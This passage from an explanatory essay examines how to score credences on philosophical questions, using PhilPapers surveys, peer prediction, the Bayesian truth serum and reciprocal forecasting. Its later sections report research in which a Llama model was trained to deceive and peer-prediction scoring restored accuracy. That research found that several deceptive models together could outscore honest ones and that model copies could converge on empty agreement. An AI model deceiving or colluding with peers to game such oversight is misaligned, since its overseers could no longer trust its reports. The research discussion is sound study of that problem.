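| 5 independent, split 3 to 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 100 independent, split 60 to 40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

This calculation gives a credence of 0.60 only by coincidence. Each voter must have about a 50.5 percent chance of being right if there are 100 independent voters, or a 60 percent chance if there are five.

The real survey shows how much the odds depend on independence. Of the 1,758 people counted on free will, 1,040 favoured compatibilism and 718 didn't, so k is 322. If each had answered independently with a 55 percent chance of being right, the odds in favour of compatibilism would be about 10^28 to 1. Nobody should be that confident about free will because of a survey. The votes clearly aren't independent, since philosophers read the same papers and learn from one another. Their answers also depend on their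 other opinions. For example, belief in God and libertarianism about free will have a correlation of 0.45 in the 2020 data.

We don't know how many independent opinions the profession contains, and the number probably varies from question to question. So the scorer can't correct the target by applying the formula to the expert share. Someone who thinks hard about why philosophers disagree might justifiably arrive at a credence of 0.9 or 0.3 in a view that 60% of experts hold, and scoring against the expert share would penalize either credence.

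### Whose opinions count

So far the list of experts has been fixed, but changing it can change a model's score a lot. In the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that among philosophers who chose either theism or atheism, 87 percent of those who don't specialize in the philosophy of religion were atheists, compared with 21 percent of those who do. A model that reports 0.87 for atheism would lose nothing against the first target and 0.44 against the second. The second loss is much worse than 0.25, which any model can guarantee against a true-or-false outcome by reporting 0.5.

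One explanation is that belief comes before specialization. People who believe in God have an obvious reason to spend a career on arguments about God, while most atheists would rather work on something else. For this to explain the whole gap without anyone changing their mind, theists would have to be about 19 times as likely as atheists to specialize. In the 2009 sample, that would mean roughly a quarter of the theists and one or two percent of the atheists specialized, which doesn't seem absurd. If this explanation is right, the specialists' opinion reflects who enters the field and is very little evidence about God.

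The other explanation is expertise. Specialists know the best versions of the arguments for God's existence and the replies to the standard objections. Other philosophers may have rejected weak versions as undergraduates and never reconsidered the arguments. If expertise explains the gap, the specialists' 21 percent is the better evidence, and the 87 percent mostly reflects the opinion of people who haven't looked closely.

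The surveys record what philosophers believe when they answer, not what they believed before they specialised, so they can't be used to tell whether the belief or the specialty came first. There is some indirect evidence that beliefs influence the choice of specialty. The gap between specialists and others on God is by far the largest in the 2009 data, where the average gap is about 9 points, and many people have firm opinions about God before they study any philosophy. Study is a more plausible explanation for the gap on Newcomb's problem, which few people have strong feelings about when they arrive at university. Among philosophers who picked a side, 70 percent of decision theorists favoured two boxes, against 59 percent of others.

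But even if selection explains most of the gap on God, that doesn't make the other philosophers right. They have their own reasons for coming to hold their views, and a department full of atheists may not test an argument for atheism very hard. So I wouldn't want a scorer to settle the matter by choosing a list of experts, since on this question that choice practically determines the answer.

### How far philosophers' opinions track the truth

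Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that a view's popularity among philosophers is evidence for it, in the way that the consensus of climate scientists is evidence about the climate. Their reason is that philosophers' views have arguably converged less over time than scientists' have. They declined again after the 2020 survey.

Some experiments give more specific reasons for doubt. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave people moral dilemmas in different orders. One pair was the trolley problem and a version in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. In 2012 they reported that the order influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In 2015 they reported that the effect persisted when philosophers had time to reflect, and among those who considered themselves experts on the topic. The order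 of the dilemmas is irrelevant to whether it is right to switch the trolley, so an expert ought to be able to ignore it.

The same effect appeared in the 2020 survey. Among philosophers who took a side, 89 percent would switch the trolley if they saw that case first, compared with 78 percent if they saw the footbridge first. The difference came almost entirely from people who refused to push the man. Of these, 84 percent would switch if they saw the trolley case first, compared with 67 percent if they saw the footbridge first. The scoring target for the trolley problem therefore shifts by about 11 points with the order of the questions.

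The philosopher Regina Rini replied in 2015 that these cases are famous within philosophy, so philosophers and laypeople in the experiments weren't really performing the same task. A philosopher who sees the footbridge case knows what is coming next and may be trying to keep their answers consistent. The 2020 data also suggest that the effect is unusual, since Bourget and Chalmers found no significant order effect in any of nine other pairs of related questions they had picked in advance, such as personal identity and teleportation. Even with the large effect, a clear majority favoured switching. The experiments are good evidence that training doesn't protect philosophers from a known bias in quick judgments about cases, but much weaker evidence about opinions on free will formed over twenty years of reading.

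Disagreement limits how reliable individual philosophers can be. If the three views on free will are rivals, at most 59 percent of the respondents are right. On Newcomb's problem the limit is 39 percent of those who answered. In *papers on metaphilosophy*, Chalmers summarizes a 2015 paper in which he measures philosophical progress by convergence to the truth on the big questions. He thinks philosophy makes less progress than the hard sciences by that measure, and he regards the reason as an open question.

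This limit applies to individuals. The voting calculation shows that a profession whose members are right 55 percent of the time could still have majorities that are nearly always right, if its members were independent enough. To test this in philosophy, we would have to compare past majorities with answers we now know, and philosophy has few of those. Philosophers are fairly optimistic about their field. In the 2020 survey, 56 percent said there is a lot of philosophical knowledge and only 4 percent said there is none, but using the survey as evidence of its own reliability would be circular.

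### Paying for forecasts of the next survey

A scorer could avoid some of these difficulties by asking what share of philosophers will favour compatibilism in the next PhilPapers survey, instead of asking for a credence in compatibilism. The survey results will resolve that question, so the Brier score can compare a forecast with a real outcome. Nobody can look up the answer in advance, and an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

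The changes between the 2009 and 2020 surveys show the kind of shift such a forecaster would have to predict. The headline figures aren't comparable, because the 2020 survey reached many more departments. Theism fell in comparable departments, for example, though the headline figure rose from 15 to 19 percent. The table below uses comparable departments in both years and counts only people who endorsed a single answer.

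| View | 2009 (%) | 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.1 | 62.8 |
| Theism | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Physicalism about the mind | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Moral realism (there are moral facts) | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| Aesthetic value is objective | 41.0 | 37.8 |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 34.5 | 38.1 |
| Classical logic | 51.6 | 39.8 |

Classical logic dropped the most here, but its non-classical rivals gained only 1.6 points. Most of the change went to "other", and the 2020 survey had made it easier to endorse several answers, so part of the drop may come from the survey's format. On aesthetic value, a shift of three or four points changed which view was more popular, which would have completely reversed a target that recorded 1 for the leading view and 0 for its rival.

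Most opinions hardly changed between the two surveys. Across 29 questions that appeared in both, the share choosing the most popular answer of 2009 rose or fell by an average of 3 percentage points. A 2009 forecast of no change would have had an average squared error of 0.0016 on those answers. A better forecaster could have improved on it by at most that amount, and some of the error is unpredictable sampling noise.

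Insight into free will could help a forecaster if philosophers tend to move toward the truth. Suppose a reporter thinks that compatibilism will gain 3 points by the next survey if it is true and lose 3 points if it is false. With a current share of 0.59 and a credence of p in compatibilism, their best forecast is

0.59 + 0.03(2p − 1).

A reporter with p = 0.9 should forecast 0.614, and one with p = 0.3 should forecast 0.578. If either gave the other's forecast, their expected loss would rise by only about 0.0013. So the scoring rule gives two people who disagree sharply about free will almost no incentive to report different forecasts, even on the generous assumption that eleven years is long enough for the truth to noticeably affect expert opinion.

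Knowing demography would probably improve a forecaster's score more than thinking about the philosophical question would. Among philosophers who took part in both surveys, most views shifted by less than 2 points, and much of the change in departments came from younger people who hadn't taken the first survey. Younger respondents in 2020 were considerably more likely to favour veganism (its correlation with year of birth was 0.27). A forecaster could reasonably predict that veganism will gain support as older philosophers retire, without having considered whether it is wrong to eat animals.

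New questions would make the task harder, because there would be no old result to copy. The 2020 survey had 70 of them. Predicting those answers takes real skill, and philosophers were poor at predicting one another's views in 2009, but it is skill at understanding philosophers. The reward would also take a long time to arrive. The last two surveys were eleven years apart, and Bourget and Chalmers don't give a date for the next one.

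### What language models already know about philosophers' opinions

If language models can already predict what philosophers think, rewarding them for matching expert shares will teach them little. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, tested this with a survey about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it is. In the survey, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, impersonate each respondent. The model received a few facts about each physicist, such as their field and years of experience, but it was given each philosopher's position in the debate, which makes the philosophers' answers easier to predict.

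The model's average ratings differed from the human averages by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 points for philosophers. OpenAI had released the model before the survey results came out, so it couldn't have memorized them. If we treat the average ratings as targets between 0 and 1, the average squared loss is about 0.01. That is small for a model now several generations old, and it is the most that training against the averages could remove.

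The model was much worse at reproducing the disagreement. The standard deviation of its ratings was 14.7 points smaller than the physicists' and 12.2 points smaller than the philosophers'. Its ratings clustered around the middle in a bell shape, while human ratings were often spread evenly across the scale or concentrated at one end.

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, found the same problem in newer models. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and asked seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer the 2020 PhilPapers questions as each philosopher would. With answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance per question was 0.062 for the philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. They ran the models at temperature 0, which removes random variation, so any variety had to come from the profiles.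 Some of the missing disagreement might return at a higher temperature.

The models also relied on stereotypes. In the PhilPapers survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. The gap averaged 69 points in the models' answers. A model that exaggerates like this could still get the share of all philosophers who favour the account about right, since specialists in ancient philosophy are a small part of the profession. It would score badly if the scorer used the specialists' share as the target.

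Training on survey answers made one of these problems worse. Shi and Haupt trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,434 answers, rewarding it for preferring a philosopher's actual answer to the opposite one. Afterwards, the correlations between its answers were closer to the human pattern, but it gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 of the 100 questions. This kind of reward encourages a model to always give the most likely answer. A proper scoring rule should work better, because when the target is a randomly chosen philosopher's answer, the best report is the share of experts who gave each answer rather than the majority view.

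A scorer can directly ask the model what percentage of philosophers favour compatibilism, rather than have it impersonate hundreds of philosophers to estimate that share. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models described the distribution of opinion in a group better than they simulated it. The model's training data may also have included the published results for the 100 PhilPapers questions.

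Models behave differently when asked for their own opinions. The philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a range of models, and Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that they often agreed with one another where philosophers disagree. They also departed from the philosophers on some questions, for example by favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, which 48 percent of philosophers consider permissible. Freeborn is cautious about calling these answers beliefs, since a model may be playing a role and can change its answer under pressure.

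A reward for matching expert shares would have the most effect here. A model that confidently favours veganism, and also knows that 18 percent of philosophers do, would learn to state 0.18 when asked for its credence. It would learn which of the two numbers to report, but nothing about animals or philosophers. Whether this usefully corrects an overconfident model or rewards conformity depends partly on how the model came to favour veganism, which the score does not measure.

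## Scoring reports against other reports

A survey of the profession happens about once a decade, and anyone can look up the published results. For a quicker target, a scorer can compare reporters' answers as they come in. *Peer prediction* methods score each report using only other participants' reports, without the true answer.

The simplest method would be to pay people for agreeing with each other, but this gives anyone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. Someone who has a bad meal at a restaurant with excellent reviews expects the next customer to enjoy the food, so a reward for agreement encourages them to report a good meal. A philosopher unpersuaded by a popular argument for compatibilism has the same reason to call it convincing.

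### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a way to reward customers for reporting honestly, even when their experience was unusually bad. Each rater reports only what they experienced. A central scorer uses that report to predict another rater's report, then applies a proper scoring rule to compare the prediction with what the other rater actually reported.

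If the products in their example are restaurants, half are good and serve an enjoyable meal 85 percent of the time, and the other half do so 45 percent of the time. After a bad meal, a customer should think the restaurant is probably one of the worse ones, but the chance that the next customer enjoys their meal is still 0.54. The first customer would therefore lie if the scorer paid for matching the next report. Under the logarithmic score, they expect to lose 0.69 by reporting the bad meal and 0.75 by reporting a good one. This is because the honest report makes the scorer predict 0.54, which is what the customer believes, while the lie makes the scorer predict 0.71, the chance after a good meal.

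Honesty is a *Nash equilibrium* here, meaning nobody can do better by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The scorer can multiply all the payments by a constant without weakening the incentive to be honest. A large enough constant makes it worthwhile to eat the meal before rating it, or read the arguments before judging them.

The guarantee requires the raters and the scorer to start with the same probabilities, including how often each type of restaurant serves a good meal. Once we know a restaurant's type, knowing one rater's experience must not help us predict another's. Different experiences must also lead to different predictions about other raters.

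In philosophy, the "meal" might be the impression that the arguments for compatibilism make on a reader. The scorer would need to know how often philosophers find compatibilism convincing if it is true, and how often if it is false. Miller and colleagues suggest that a website could estimate the equivalent figures for products from past ratings, for example by defining one type of product as one that gets good ratings 70 percent of the time. A scorer could do the same for philosophical views, but a view of that type would just be one that convinces 70 percent of philosophers, whether or not it is true. The method rewards reports for carrying information about whatever makes the raters agree, which is mostly the food in the case of restaurants but might be either the truth or a shared graduate school reading list in the case of philosophers.

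### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't require the scorer to know any of these probabilities. In his *Bayesian truth serum*, each participant gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other participants will give each answer. A participant who chooses answer k gets a score of

log(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j log(p_j / x_j).

Here x_j is the share of participants who chose answer j, p_j is this participant's prediction of that share, and y_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part is positive if the chosen answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is a logarithmic score for the participant's predictions, with a maximum of zero. The positive constant α sets how much the predictions count.

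This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. The restaurant example shows how it works when there are very many customers and all of them are honest.

| Restaurant | Share who say "good" | Average prediction of that share | First part of score for "good" | First part of score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better type | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.73 |
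| Worse type | 0.45 | 0.61 | −0.30 | 0.38 |

A customer who has had a bad meal has a credence of 0.79 that the restaurant is the worse type. Their expected score is 0.15 for saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good". A customer who has had a good meal has an expected score of 0.04 for saying "good" and −0.34 for saying "bad". The scorer calculates the scores from the answers and predictions alone, but the customers need to know the 85 and 45 percent figures, because the proof assumes that they share a prior and differ only in what they have experienced.

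MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists applications to chess, medical diagnosis, political forecasting and artistic judgment. Artistic judgment is the closest to philosophy, since no announcement will settle which painting was better. To get credences instead of votes, a scorer could offer ranges such as "0.6 to 0.8" as the possible answers. A philosopher would then maximize their expected score by choosing the range that contains their actual credence. The serum rewards honest reporting regardless of the quality of the opinion, so this would hold even if they had reached that credence through a terrible argument.

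### Surprisingly popular answers

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to try to find the correct answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is a minority answer. Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65 say yes because Philadelphia is the city they have heard of. The people who say yes expect most others to agree. Many who say no also expect most others to say yes, because they know how tempting the mistake is. If people predict on average that 73 percent will say yes, "yes" is less popular than predicted, and the rule correctly selects "no".

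The argument for the rule is short. Suppose a share a of people would accept a claim if it were true, and a smaller share b would accept it if it were false. Everyone knows both numbers but not whether the claim is true. Someone with a credence of p in the claim predicts a share of

pa + (1 − p)b,

which lies between b and a. So the average prediction also lies between them. If the claim is true, the actual share is a, which is above the average prediction. If it is false, the actual share is b, which is below it. Whether a majority accepts the claim doesn't matter.

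For example, take the reporter who expected 60 percent of philosophers to accept compatibilism if it is true and 50 percent if it is false. If all philosophers shared those expectations and had an average credence of 0.7 in compatibilism, they would predict 57 percent on average. A result of 60 percent would show that compatibilism is true, and 50 percent that it is false. It would be extraordinary for a method to extract the truth about free will from people who don't know it.

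### The rule applied to philosophers

We have the data to try this, because Bourget and Chalmers ran a *metasurvey* alongside their 2009 survey, asking philosophers to predict the results. The 216 participants in the target group were off by an average of 14.8 percentage points, roughly the difference between an even split and a split of 65 to 35. Participants also greatly underestimated how many people would give an "other" answer, so the figures below leave those answers out and rescale the rest to add up to 100.

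| View | Predicted (%) | Actual (%) | Difference | View the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 76.0 | 83.3 | +7.3 | Atheism |
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7 | 45.7 | −22.0 | Aesthetic value is objective |
| Physicalism about the mind | 72.4 | 67.6 | −4.8 | Non-physicalism |
| Taking two boxes | 60.0 | 59.6 | −0.4 | Taking one box |
| Compatibilism | 56.7 | 69.4 | +12.7 | Compatibilism |

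Two thirds of those who took a side accept physicalism, but the rule rejects it because philosophers expected it to be even more popular. The verdict on Newcomb's problem means very little because it depends on a gap of less than half a point. If we treat both groups as random samples, chance could easily produce a gap of two or three points.

The leading view was clearly more popular than philosophers predicted on 23 of the 30 questions. Predictions were almost exactly right on five more, and only physicalism and empiricism led while being clearly less popular than predicted. People who are unsure of a percentage often guess a number near the middle, which could explain much of this pattern. Such guesses make large majorities look surprisingly popular whether or not the majority is right. For example, philosophers predicted that 70.5 percent would choose to switch the trolley, and 89.9 percent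 did.

In the Philadelphia case, the rule works because it picks up what a knowledgeable minority knows. If specialists are the knowledgeable minority in philosophy, the rule should tend to select their view. It does so on aesthetic value, where 74 percent of specialists in aesthetics who took a side were objectivists, but not on God, where most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, or on laws of nature. Philosophers of science were much more sympathetic than others to David Hume's view that laws merely summarize regularities, but the rule selects the rival view, which was 18 points more popular than predicted.

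The more basic problem is that nobody in the metasurvey had seen the correct answers. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can explain why others say Philadelphia, but people who say Philadelphia usually can't explain why others say Harrisburg. In the debate about physicalism, each side has an explanation of why the other is mistaken. The proof also requires philosophers to expect physicalism to be more popular if it is true than if it is false. In practice, they probably base their predictions on their colleagues and the articles they have read. If so, the surprises in the table show only that philosophers are wrong about what other philosophers believe.

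Shared arguments can also make the rule give the wrong answer even when philosophers connect their predictions with the truth. Suppose compatibilism is false and 50 percent of philosophers would normally support it, but a clever fallacy has persuaded another 12 percent. If philosophers haven't noticed how far the fallacy has spread, they will still predict 57 percent. Actual support is 62 percent, so the rule selects compatibilism as true.

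Publishing the survey creates a different problem. A philosopher who knew the results could have predicted 83.3 percent support for atheism when asked in 2010. If everyone had made that prediction and nobody had changed their mind, no answer would have been surprisingly popular, and the rule would not have selected an answer on whether God exists.

The truth serum also relies on supporters of a view estimating its popularity to be higher than opponents do. The metasurvey doesn't clearly confirm this. On average, philosophers underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.4. But most people hold majority views, which nearly everyone underestimated, so these averages don't show whether supporters of a given view gave higher estimates for it than opponents did.

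### Forecasting other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* asks people only to predict others' answers, not to give their own opinion. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. As with any substitute target, this rewards people for forecasting the target rather than the truth. The hope is that skilled forecasters will expect the other team to be skilled too, and so conclude that their best estimate of the truth is also the best forecast of the other team's median.

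In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, 2021, including oil prices, COVID cases in India and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the same prize went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. In the control group, five winners were drawn at random. The errors below are on a scale where zero is the control group's average error and one unit is its standard deviation, so lower numbers are better.

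| Group | People | Median error of best estimates | Median error of full forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best estimates, the difference between the two paid groups was well within chance. On full forecasts, which also included estimates of how high or low each quantity might go, the people paid for matching outcomes did slightly better. Both paid groups beat the control group on both measures, which is good evidence that a panel can replace the outcome as an incentive. However, Karger and colleagues paid the panel for matching the actual outcomes and chose it for its record on questions that resolved, and philosophy has no panel with such a record.

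The second study was closer to the philosophical case. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. Since the country could follow only one course, most of these questions would never resolve. After two weeks, the teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both thought that combining mask mandates, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives.

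The forecasters also predicted deaths without any sudden change in policy, and that question did resolve. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had already recorded just under 317,000 by late September. Some later research supported parts of their ranking of policies, and the baseline error doesn't show that the ranking was wrong. But the teams had read the same epidemiological models and news, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

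When Karger and colleagues surveyed the participants afterwards, 12 of the 19 who answered said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't. One reason to misreport is having information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. But someone who invents a new argument about free will can't assume that the other team will also think of it in the same two weeks.

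### Markets that resolve themselves

A *self-resolving prediction market* deals with private information by scoring people against someone who knows more than they do. Participants state their credences one after another, and each can see all earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. It then uses the logarithmic score to pay all but a few participants according to how well their credences match the final one.

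To see why this could encourage honesty, suppose a participant has a credence of 0.7 in a claim. They know that the final reporter will have all their information plus one more clue, which points the right way 70 percent of the time. If the clue is favourable, which has a probability of 0.58, the final credence will be 0.845. If it is unfavourable, it will be 0.5. The expected final credence is

0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70.

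A participant's best report is the expected value of the target, which in this case is their actual credence. It is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and expect the others to do the same.

The random closing time solves a problem that Miller and colleagues noticed when raters report in sequence. The last rater has no incentive to be honest because there is no later report to score theirs against. The rater before them is then scored against an unreliable report, so they lose their incentive too, and so on back to the first rater. If nobody knows who will be last, this chain has no obvious starting point.

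The calculation assumes that the final reporter interprets the evidence the way the participant would. Later philosophers have more arguments available, but they may weigh them differently. An incompatibilist who expects a committed compatibilist to report last should state a high credence in compatibilism, however weak they think the case for it is.

### Correcting a proxy's errors

Another approach accepts that the available answer is unreliable and corrects for its mistakes. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start with a proxy, such as another person's answer, that is sometimes wrong. Let e₁ be the probability that the proxy says "false" when the claim is true, and e₀ the probability that it says "true" when the claim is false. Let L₁ and L₀ be the losses that the reporter's credence would receive if the claim were true or false. The corrected loss is

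[(1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the proxy says "true", and

[(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if it says "false".

We can check this by averaging the two corrected losses over the proxy's possible values. If the claim is true, the proxy is "true" with probability 1 − e₁ and "false" with probability e₁. Before dividing by 1 − e₀ − e₁, the coefficients of L₀ are −(1 − e₁)e₁ and e₁(1 − e₁), which cancel. The coefficient of L₁ is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀ = 1 − e₀ − e₁, so the division leaves L₁. If the claim is false, the same steps leave L₀.

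The example below corrects the Brier score for a report of 0.7, using a proxy that labels 20 percent of true claims false and 30 percent of false claims true.

| | Proxy says "true" | Proxy says "false" | Average corrected loss | Brier loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | −0.07 (80% of the time) | 0.73 (20%) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Claim is false | −0.07 (30%) | 0.73 (70%) | 0.49 | 0.49 |

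Without the correction, someone with a credence of 0.7 would report 0.65, the probability they would assign to the proxy being "true" (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3). With the correction, their best report is 0.7. Surrogate scoring therefore rewards honest credences in the claim itself and, on average, gives more accurate reporters better scores. It would be an excellent way to score credences about free will if we knew philosophers' error rates.

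Measuring the proxy's error rates directly requires known answers, and philosophy has hardly any. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the error rates from patterns of agreement. Suppose 60 percent of the claims in a batch are true, and two people judge them independently, each with an 80 percent chance of being right. They will agree on 68 percent of the claims, and each will accept 56 percent. But two people who are each right only 20 percent of the time would produce the same figures on a batch in which 40 percent of the claims are true. To tell these cases apart, the scorer needs to know whether more than half of the claims are true. Liu and colleagues tested their method on 14 sets of real forecasts, and it assessed people's accuracy better than other peer-prediction methods did.

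Philosophy can supply the last piece of information. If a batch lists three rival views on each question, at most one view in three is true. The other assumptions are much harder to meet. The claims have to be similar enough for someone to be equally reliable on all of them, which is hard to believe of claims as different as theism and two-boxing. People's errors also have to be independent once the truth is fixed. Two philosophers who learned the subject from the same teacher will often agree, and the method will count their agreement as accuracy.

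A weak proxy makes scores noisy even if we know its error rates. If philosophers are right 55 percent of the time, the corrected loss for a report of 0.7 is −1.71 when the proxy is "true" and 2.29 when it is "false". The average loss is still 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false, but it would take a very large number of questions to tell a good reporter from a bad one.

### Peer prediction for language models

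In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. One model's answer is the source, another's is the target, and a separate model called the expert estimates how probable the target's answer is. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

A source scores well if seeing its answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. The models write out their reasoning, so the expert usually sees several hundred words and not just a yes or no.

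For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected about 37,000 questions from 85 fields and hid the correct answers. They first damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. The answers came from four copies of the same model, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the expert was a tiny 135-million-parameter model. The training restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter model restored less.

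In separate experiments, the score distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones better when the expert was weaker relative to the models it was assessing. Peer prediction still worked when those models were over 100 times the expert's size. A model that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends more on the witness than a capable one does, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more harm.

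These results are impressive for a method that uses no answer key, and developers want a method that still works when models know more than their graders. But the damaged model had known many of the answers before Qiu and colleagues taught it to deceive, and three of the four copies that supplied the new training answers were trying to be honest. The method recovered knowledge the models already had, which is a different task from reaching a better view about free will.

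The results also varied a lot by subject. Qiu and colleagues found that average peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that the method does better in science because the models' starting assumptions differ less there. The humanities questions had recorded answers, which are needed to calculate the correlation. There is little reason to expect better results on philosophical questions that have none.

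### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Under every guarantee so far, honesty is the best strategy if others are honest. Other strategies can also be stable, and some give better scores. In the restaurant example, honest customers lose 0.63 each on average under the original method. If every customer instead says "good" without tasting the food, the scorer always predicts "good" with probability 0.71 and is always right, so each customer loses only 0.34. A customer who said "bad" would lose 0.62, so nobody can gain by deviating alone.

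Suppose a mechanism scores people only against the reports of others. If I expect everyone to state a view that none of us holds, it is in my interest to state it too. A researcher commenting under The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) describes this as a fairly generic result for such mechanisms. Karger and colleagues give an example in which three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their forecasts match. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all answer zero. Each is an equilibrium. If everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, only the first is still an equilibrium.

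Later methods make empty agreement less attractive. Under the truth serum, people score exactly zero if they all give the same answer and predict that everyone will. Honest customers score more than that on average if α is less than 1. Qiu and colleagues' score subtracts what the expert could already predict, so an answer that everyone always gives should earn nothing.

That protection depends on the expert knowing the participants' strategy. Suppose an expert still assumes that customers are honest, and so gives "good" a probability of 0.65 before seeing any report. Customers who always say "good" then earn 0.09 each, while honest ones earn about 0.02. Qiu and colleagues found a similar weakness with four Llama models and a 7-billion-parameter expert. A single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. A smaller expert resisted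 deception better, although its results were mixed once three of the four models were deceptive.

The obvious uninformative way to report philosophical credences is to give 0.5 on every question, perhaps with a paragraph on how reasonable people disagree. Human participants would have to coordinate on this answer, but copies of a language model can converge on it without communicating because they already answer alike. Training that rewards them for predicting one another could strengthen this habit.

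### Shared mistakes

Even models that are trying to answer correctly can agree because they share the same mistakes. Different companies train their models on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs. Freeborn found that models often agreed with one another on PhilPapers questions where philosophers disagree.

Suppose two models are each right on 60 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will agree 52 percent of the time. Now suppose both models repeat the same source on 80 percent of the questions, and that source is also right 60 percent of the time. They will agree on about 90 percent of the questions, although neither is more accurate than before. A scorer who estimates accuracy from agreement, and assumes independent errors, will conclude that each model is right about 95 percent of the time.

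Peer prediction can lower a model's score for correcting a mistake that its peers share. Suppose an expert has learned that the models agree 90 percent of the time, and would otherwise consider "yes" and "no" equally likely. A model that repeats the shared mistake scores log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for each peer it matches, while a model that alone gives the right answer scores log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for each peer. Adding more models doesn't help if they learned from the same source. Liu and colleagues assume that people's information is independent once the truth is fixed. They write that without this assumption, no mechanism can truthfully elicit predictions unless it has access to the answer.

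Qiu and colleagues' partial reply is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A model that explains the tempting mistake could therefore help the expert predict its peers' answers, and so earn a good score despite disagreeing with them. This seems plausible in mathematics, where working through the problem shows which step is the mistake. In the debate about free will, incompatibilists say that compatibilists have changed the subject, and compatibilists say that incompatibilists have confused being caused with being forced. Either explanation would help an expert predict what the other side will say, so both could earn a good score even though at least one is wrong.

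## Does matching expert opinion reward conformity?

Scoring credences against a survey or against other reporters can penalize someone for being right when most people are wrong. In the case of surveys, the complaint is that the reward encourages conformity. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. When the target is the expert share, the best report is the expert share.
2. Copying the expert share requires no reasoning about the question.
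3. Training strengthens whatever behaviour it rewards.
4. So training a model against expert shares strengthens copying over reasoning.

Take a view that 30 percent of philosophers favour. A copyist reports 0.3, and someone who has worked through the arguments independently reports 0.8. These are their Brier losses:

| Scored against | Copyist (0.3) | Independent reasoner (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| The survey, if the view is true | 0 | 0.25 |
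| The survey, if the view is false | 0 | 0.25 |
| The truth, if the view is true | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| The truth, if the view is false | 0.09 | 0.64 |

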